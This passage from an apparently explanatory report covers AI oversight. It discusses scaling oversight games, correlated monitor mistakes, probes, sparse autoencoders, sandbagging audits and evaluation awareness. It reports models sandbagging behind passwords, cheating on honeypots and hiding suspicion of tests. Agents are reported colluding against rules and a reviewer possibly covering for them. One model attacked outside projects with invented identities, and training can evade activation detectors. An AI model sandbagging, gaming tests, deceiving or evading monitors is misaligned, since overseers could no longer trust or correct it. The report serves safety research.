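In Debate and Wargames, s was close to zero, so stronger opponents were hardly more difficult to beat. In Backdoor Code, s was large, but overseers started so far ahead that even the strongest opponents got little more than half of their flaws past the weakest overseers. The choice of oversight method can therefore matter as much as the difference in ability. In a good method, the overseer starts ahead and gains more from being smarter.

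The flat curves may reflect these particular games more than oversight in general. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI escaped. Strong and weak models used similar strategies, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at producing flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect. The flaws were often obvious to people, so a game with subtler ones might favour the opponent more.

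### Overseeing in several steps

A weak overseer might do better if it does not have to judge the strongest system directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose s is 1 for both overseers and opponents, the overseer has a 400-point head start at equal ability, and the target system is 800 points stronger in general ability. Overseeing it in one step leaves the overseer 400 points behind in the game, with a 9.1% chance of success. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and has a 76% chance of winning it. The chance of winning all four is 0.76^4, or 33%, so nested oversight does much better than a single step in this case but still fails about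 two times in three.

Nesting can help only when overseers already have the head start. Without it, extra steps lower the chance of successful oversight. A 400-point gap gives a 9.1% chance in one step, while two 200-point steps give 0.24^2, or 5.8%.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in each game against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, using the best number of steps. The rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. None of these rates would be good enough for a system that could do serious damage.

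These estimates are extrapolations from models that spanned only 274 rating points. The strongest dated from early 2025, and the researchers told the models to deceive rather than training them to. In practice, the oversight steps may also depend on each other. If an early overseer approves a model with a hidden fault, that model may pass the fault on to the next. The study is more useful for its method, which developers could apply to realistic tasks, than for its predictions about current systems.

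Oversight also has to work repeatedly. If each generation of models has a probability p of an oversight failure, and any failure would mean permanent loss of control, the probability of keeping control through n generations is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, that probability falls below half after seven generations.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An Elo rating does not show which mistakes an overseer makes. Two equally capable models could fail on completely different questions, in which case each could catch many of the other's errors, or they could fail on the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure builds on this formula:

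k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% of questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 96%, k is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.78. Each model then shares eight in ten of its mistakes with the other, instead of the one in ten expected by chance. If one model monitored the other by working out the answers itself, it would miss most of the other's errors, despite being 90% accurate. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

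The researchers first tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Without an answer key, nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Keeping a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to avoid this bias.

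They then compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is unclear. These were knowledge and reasoning tests, so models' mistakes might overlap less when they look for sabotage in an agent's actions. If the pattern carries over, a panel of several strong monitors would provide less protection than their individual scores suggest.

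Differences between models can also help a weaker one teach a stronger one. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%, and they gained more when the two models had made different mistakes. But the smaller models were more accurate on these tasks before the larger ones were trained, so the result does not show that an overseer can improve a system that already outperforms it.

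### AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face investigation tested AI oversight on real misbehaviour. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents and checked what they could. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits over six days. METR thinks it would have been impossible in that time without AI help, but that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the reviewers made.

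One reviewer overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It did not clearly say that the malicious code with the innocent label was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reviewer, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents had approved it.

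The researchers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that cooperated against the rules might have made it more inclined to cover for them. A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents. But if the trend Goel and colleagues found continues, using another company's model as the reviewer will help less as models become more capable.

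## Reading a model's internal state

Even when a model writes little reasoning and its actions look ordinary, interpretability researchers can try to read the computation behind its behaviour directly. In a transformer, every token has a long list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The list at a given layer is called the token's activation vector. In Beam, this vector has 5,120 numbers, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens produces about half a billion numbers at a single layer. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each piece of information across many of them.

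The three main techniques differ in how much they are meant to explain. A probe uses the activations to predict one thing, such as whether a request is malicious. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into a large set of features, and circuit tracing follows how those features combine to produce an output.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. It flags the token if

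σ(w · x + b) > τ

Here x is the activation vector, w is the probe's weight vector, b is a constant and τ is the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose activation vectors had only three numbers, and training had produced w = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = −0.5. For x = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. For x = (0.5, 1, 1), the score is −0.75, and σ(−0.75) ≈ 0.32. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first vector, and a threshold of 0.9 flags neither.

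Linear probes need little compute even as models grow. A probe on one layer of Beam needs 5,120 multiplications per token, while Beam uses about 23 billion weights per token. Probes may also work better on larger models, because they reuse the model's own computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. If that ratio held, a probe on a model ten times larger would perform as well as a classifier ten times larger, with almost no extra compute.

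Labelled data is the main expense in training a probe. A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so developers have to train a new one for each new model. They can reuse the labelled text, though, by running it through the new model.

Labels are easy to get for some questions and very hard for others. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Researchers trained the probes on very simple material, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. They worked across several base models and kinds of trigger. But Anthropic had planted the misbehaviour, and it left open whether deception that arose naturally would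 be as easy to detect.

### Probes in products

The probes companies now run in their products are mostly meant to detect misuse by users, which is easier to label than deception by the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

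Their main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. If a prompt of a million tokens contains 100 harmful ones that score 10, and the rest score −0.5, the average is −0.499, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the highest score instead detects the harmful tokens, but any one of the million tokens could cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares these three approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

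| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed over several messages | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average score | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Probe, highest scores | 0% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Probe, highest window | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The window design solved the long-prompt problem even though the team trained it only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. In some attacks, another model disguised a harmful request by rewriting it as part of a story. No design reliably caught these attacks without also raising many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

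The main argument for probes is that they cost little to run. The window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. When the team sent Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, on a measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The error bars are wide, so the ranking by error rate is less certain than the cost saving.

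Combining a probe with a text classifier may also help because they fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This is useful because capable language models make many of the same mistakes.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate probe with far more data. Their probe for Beam has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from 52,000 conversations, and its accuracy was still improving at that point. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, and set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared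 with 72.7% for Kimi K3.

That comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage. On whole conversations, the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred, which matters if software has to interrupt the model at the right moment. Text monitors did better on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

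The probe's performance also varied with the source of the data. At a stricter threshold, it caught 92% of harmful conversations from the team's automated attacks but 73% of those from deployment data. A language model supplied all the training labels, which reduces human effort, but the probe may learn the labeller's mistakes. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, and the probe cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking program had no chance to adapt to the probe beforehand, so the test provides little evidence of how well the probe would withstand an adaptive attack.

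### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only answer the question its labels pose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, because it learns its own set of features by trying to rebuild activations from as few of them as possible. It represents an activation vector x as

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the loss

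L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers then look at the text on which a feature is most active and try to name the feature.

If x = (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, two features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild x exactly, with strength 5 and a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Lowering that feature's strength to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design that reduces such biases in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse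 Autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

As models learn more concepts, the set of features has to grow. In 2024, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on large commercial models. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that people could interpret many of them.

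At this size, SAEs take a great deal of compute to train and a great deal of work to label. Reconstruction error can fall slowly as features are added. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an error of about 0.61 × n^(−0.12) for small SAEs with n features, trained on numerical summaries of astronomy abstracts. Doubling the number of features cuts that error by only 8%, and halving it would take about 320 times as many features. Large language models may follow a different curve. Labelling 34 million features at one minute each would take one person more than 300 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, which also need checking.

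### Whether more features mean more understanding

Low reconstruction error turned out to be weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Auditors can't run this check on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

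Very large sets of SAE features can also respond less reliably than moderate ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found this in vision models. It compared the features with concepts that people had labelled, then changed one attribute of a picture at a time and checked whether the matching features responded.

Models also do not become easier to interpret as they grow. Zimmermann (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret nine vision networks using two common kinds of explanation. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets helped, and the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones. This was an early result on image models and predates most work on SAEs. However, the study directly tested the hope that better models organise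 their knowledge in ways people find clearer, and it found no sign of that.

Practical tests damaged the reputation of SAEs more than these doubts about their features did. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAE features to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and used less compute. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that SAEs did not consistently beat simple methods, even on tasks that seemed to suit them, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset. However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reported that probes using SAE features outperformed probes using raw activations.

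These tests gave the linear probe labelled examples and a known target, the conditions under which a probe should do best. The stronger argument for SAEs is that they might reveal something an auditor did not think to look for. That benefit is much harder to measure, and it depends on SAEs finding most of the features that matter.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show which ones caused the output. Circuit tracing tries to find out by estimating how much each feature contributes to later ones. In the simplest version, the contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

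cᵢⱼ = fᵢ × wᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is again the strength of feature i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Researchers draw the largest contributions as a diagram running from the prompt to the answer. They then test the diagram by changing a feature inside the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes one such test, from 2026 research on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The researchers assigned each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations that shows how inclined the model is to say that word later. They then asked about "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". The model answers 8 without writing "spider", so a reasoning monitor can't detect that intermediate step, but the concept is present in the activations. When the researchers replaced the direction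 for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

The method still leaves much unexplained. Such swaps redirected 54–70% of the answers across 50 questions of this kind. About 25 concepts were active at once in the middle layers, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. The rest may be mostly routine processing, or it may include things that no word in the vocabulary describes.

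Human effort is the main obstacle to doing this for larger models and longer tasks. With 200 active features, there are 19,900 pairs to consider, and doubling the features roughly quadruples the pairs. Each diagram also explains only one output, while an agent may produce thousands in a single run. Two papers describe methods that could reduce this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small number of the model's own neurons can describe a circuit, in which case researchers might not need to train an SAE first. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes building a shared set of features from a panel of models and using it to audit new ones. The method separately reports whatever the shared set does not cover, so an auditor can see when a new model contains something unfamiliar.

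### A game of catching sandbaggers

Tests of a single method tend to show it at its best because the researchers know what they are looking for. AISI had found that deception probes worked very well on models it had simply told to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest at AISI, with help from FAR.AI and Anthropic, to learn whether any method would work for auditors who did not know the answer in advance.

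A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The red team had trained both to imitate the answers of a real but weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

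The blue team first had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and it recommended only Cedar for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

After the game, the teams worked together to see what else might have helped. The table covers all ten methods.

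| Method | Tested during the game? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Yes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Yes | Raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's |
| Asking the model to write the user's side | Afterwards | No clear difference between honest and sandbagging models |
| Deception probes | Yes | Correctly pointed to Cedar, but the models' odd habits set them off |
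| Sandbagging probes | Afterwards | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Afterwards | Sometimes raised sandbaggers' scores, but unreliably |
| Sparse autoencoders | Afterwards | Found some suspicious features, with a risk of false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Yes | Restored full performance, but also improved some honest models |
| Training on answers from other tests | Yes | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
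| Training the model not to refuse | Yes | No improvement |

Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase, and the blue team lost partly because it distrusted them. Cedar's deception scores were high on test after test, but the team couldn't confirm that the probes were measuring deception. It could see that double negatives triggered them, and it had no way to subtract that effect. As a check on the probes for Oak, the team told the model to underperform. The scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored them.

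SAE features can also make an honest model look like it is sandbagging. In Cedar, a feature described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active during the tests than in chat, which looks like evidence of sandbagging. But in the original, honest version of the model, the most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing an unethical request, although the model wasn't refusing anything. An auditor who saw that feature in an unknown model could easily have accused it of sandbagging. The blue team also used existing SAEs for the original model because it didn't have time to train new ones for each suspect.

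The most useful method was training on a single correct answer, which does not require reading a model's internals. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak and learnt only afterwards that it worked on that model too. It was less good at detecting sandbagging, because one honest model also gained ten percentage points on a hard science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away possible sandbagging before measuring a model's capabilities, whether or not they can prove it was there.

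One contest can't give reliable detection rates, especially with a single blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same 70-billion-parameter model. The red team also built the underperformance in directly, so the models may not have represented what they were doing as deception. A model that started sandbagging on its own might represent the deception more clearly, which would make it easier for a probe to detect, or it might resist the training that worked in this contest.

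### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These answers could make features easier for auditors to interpret. In one test, the researchers had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and an oracle recovered the word from the model's activations. Oracles improved as their training data grew in amount and variety, so the method can benefit from scale without a person labelling each feature.

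Anthropic also uses a method of this kind in its pre-release audits of models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes its Natural Language Autoencoders. One part turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the information. Anthropic found with this method that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 often process far more information than they write in their reasoning.

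A close match doesn't prove that a person will understand the description correctly. Training the two parts together could produce wording that gives a close match but misleads a reader. Auditors can guard against this by treating a description as a hypothesis to test, for example by changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

### Internals as a fallback for written reasoning

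The case for relying on a model's internals is that they must contain the information behind its answers. Astra could write about sunlight on a desk and still answer a history question, so it must have worked out the answer internally. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, adds that monitors that read only text must be capable enough to follow the model they supervise, and cannot detect information the model has but does not express. A probe draws on the model's own internal representations, so a weak overseer with a good probe might be able to monitor a much stronger system. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues call internal methods "a promising backstop", though not yet a mature one.

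*Pando* (2026) tested this fallback on a small scale. Its researchers trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules, each a short decision tree over ten pieces of information. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models explained their rules honestly, no internal method beat asking them. When the explanations were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the output helped. Most other methods did not, because they failed to separate what drove the decision from everything else the model represented.

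The opposing position is that developers may not have the labelled examples they need to train a reliable probe for deception. Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, points out that every kind of monitoring is much harder when nobody knows what to look for, and that real examples make it possible to train a probe. Companies have plenty of examples of people asking for help with cyberattacks, but very few of a capable model deceiving its developers on its own initiative. Their examples of deception come mostly from models that researchers told or trained to deceive. A probe trained on those may learn to detect something that accompanies deception in today's models, such as stating falsehoods, and miss deception that involves no false statement. The red team relied on this when it chose the hacking challenges and a game of noughts and crosses, where a model can underperform without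 saying anything untrue.

Reading a model's internal state may get harder as models grow larger. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, an essay on monitoring agents, describes results in which probes did worse on larger models and harder tasks. AISI suggests practising on chess programs that already play better than any human, to prepare for models with concepts that people lack. It also notes that researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words on which it is active. They would need another method if a model did most of its reasoning between words.

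The two positions mostly concern different tasks, and the evidence so far favours the first for detecting misuse and the second for detecting deception. For known kinds of misuse, probes are already about as accurate as text monitors in some tests, use far less compute, and don't depend on the model writing down its reasoning. But written reasoning was most valuable for letting people find misbehaviour they had not anticipated, as OpenAI's staff did when an agent wrote "Let's hack". A probe cannot do that, because someone has to choose beforehand what it should detect. Activation Oracles and Natural Language Autoencoders come closest to replacing this open-ended reading, but they have the shortest track record.

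Like written reasoning, internal methods could lose their value if developers train models against them. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training can teach a model to evade detectors that read its activations. The game's rules therefore barred the red team from training against such detectors, to represent a developer who keeps its probes out of training. Alfano and colleagues want to find out whether probe scores could serve as a training signal, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well probes would work on a model trying to evade them. A developer who uses some probes in training would need to keep others entirely separate and check that those still detect what they were built to detect.

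## Why safety tests can mislead as models improve

Developers judge refusal training, monitors and probes by their test results, but a test that worked well on one model can give misleading results on the next. The new model may recognise the test, or the test's attacks may be too easy. A higher safety score may reflect only greater general ability. When failures become rare, a test may be too small to find any.

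### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can look less dangerous than it is. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model may underperform on a test of dangerous skills or behave better than it would in real use. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to search the web for obscure facts but instead recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

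Models seldom mentioned being tested until 2025. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously remarked on being tested in 1 or 2% of cases, and describes a later jump from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from making almost no such remarks to nearly the American level within a few months.

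Researchers usually get such figures by having another model read the tested model's chain of thought and flag any suspicion of being tested. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's system card.

| Setting | Model | Runs that voiced a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests and effort | Astra | 41.1% |
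| The same tests, maximum effort | Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated internal coding work | Astra | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

The coding figures are probably so much lower than Apollo's because the coding tests were more realistic. OpenAI took real conversations between its staff and coding agents, had Astra write the next turn, and used another model to imitate the tools. It then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

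OpenAI also looks for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A narrower category, "oversight gaming", covers cases where that reasoning seems to lead to the behaviour under test and so undermines the result. OpenAI tells the monitor what the testers have planted so that the monitor can ignore harmless remarks, such as a mention that a grader will check the answer. But OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor reading the text can't establish what caused the behaviour.

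### Why silence proves little

Some models suspect they are being tested without stating it. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it also acted as if it were being tested when its reasoning showed no sign of that idea. Anthropic's report on two later models, copied in *Claude Fable 5*, also describes significant evaluation awareness that the models did not always state.

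A model can also mention tests more often for reasons that have little to do with recognising them. Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. The summary's companion page, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Anthropic attributes this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

If a model often doesn't write down its suspicion that it is being tested, a transcript that mentions no suspicion is weak evidence that it had none. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of its runs. If it writes the suspicion down in 90% of those runs, then 5% of all runs contain an unwritten suspicion and 50% contain none, so the model suspected a test in 9% (5/55) of the runs that mention no suspicion. If it writes the suspicion down in only 30% of those runs, the figure is 41% (35/85).

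Astra often writes very little reasoning and controls what it writes much more than earlier models did, so a lack of voiced suspicion is weaker evidence that it has none than it was for those models. For the same reason, if the voiced rate fell in a later model, testers could not tell whether the model had become less suspicious or just less likely to say so. Astra's voiced rate rose even though its reasoning had become less informative, which suggests that the true rise since GPT-5.5 may be larger than the table shows.

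### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognize that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether this awareness affects its behavior, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behavior changes too.

Anthropic suppressed a direction in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that separates testing from ordinary conversation. Its safety report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour and fewer remarks about tests. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so the increase probably did not come just from disturbing the model. With the direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than the unmodified Opus 4.5. The ordinary audit therefore probably made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better behaved than it was.

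In a simpler experiment from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt of a honeypot task, which tempts a model to cheat. The added sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. Anthropic built Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from the same underlying model, so Mythos 5.2 would probably react similarly.

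Fable 5.2 had also looked unusually honest across a wider set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Fable 5.2 may therefore have cheated less on the honeypots because it is better at spotting them, not because it is more honest. The work took a couple of days, and the prompt experiment used only one environment, so the size of the effect could easily change with more testing.

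Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was false.

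A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. An agent that thinks a blocked web page is a test of persistence might look for a way around the block, and so fail a test of restraint. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Beliefs about purpose could also explain why a single line affected Fable 5.2 so much, since the line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

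A model can also be dangerous in real use if it mistakenly believes it is being tested. For Astra's release, AISI simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The attacks are less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, but AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't permitted to do.

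OpenAI tried to account for models' awareness of being tested by excluding every simulated coding task in which either model voiced it. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer across the remaining ones. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this method can't exclude runs in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

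OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. It discusses evaluation awareness as a limitation of fixed tests. Monitoring real use largely avoids that problem, but it finds failures only after the model has started work.

### Attacks that are too easy

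Testing every model against a fixed set of attacks makes their scores comparable. But the attacks usually predate the defence, and developers may have trained against them or similar ones. Image defences that scored well on standard attacks failed when researchers adapted the attacks to them.

An average success rate over a fixed set of attacks also does not show whether an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Suppose two defences each let through 1% of attempts in a test of 100 attacks. Against the first defence, every attack has a 1% chance of working. Someone who tries all 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, but needs about as many attempts again for the next harmful request. Against the second, one attack always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who finds the working attack can use it every time and share it with others.

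OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak tests come closer to measuring this, because a defence passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. The result still depends on how good the attacking program is.

A monitor's score also depends on which attacks testers choose. AISI reported in November 2026 that the share of attacks that one monitor missed rose from under 1% to 23% when testers chose better attacks.

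Small changes in a test can affect the results as much as the attack does. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the rules more explicitly prohibited it. A tester who used only the stricter rules would have reported an accurate rate but missed the much higher one under the vague instructions that agents often get in practice.

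The choice of test cases can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. If an old and a new model each failed in 1% of conversations, but in unrelated ones, then on a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 99%, although neither is safer. OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic.

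### When a safety score measures general ability

A model may do better on a safety test simply because it has become better at tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They studied 24 base models, trained only to predict text, and 22 chat models, also trained to follow instructions. They collected each model's scores on 14 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

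To combine these scores, they put them in a table A with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then calculated how strongly each pair of benchmarks agreed about which models were better, which gives a correlation matrix C. The capability scores are

capability scores = Av

where v is the leading eigenvector of C, a list of weights that is largest for the benchmarks that agree most with the others. This single score captured 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models. It also rose closely with training compute, with a correlation of 0.96 in both groups.

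Finally, they compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the models' ranks. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both measures except that the top two swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value near 1 means that more capable models do better on the safety test, and a value near −1 means that they do worse. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

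| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.83 |
| Correct moral judgements (ETHICS) | 0.80 |
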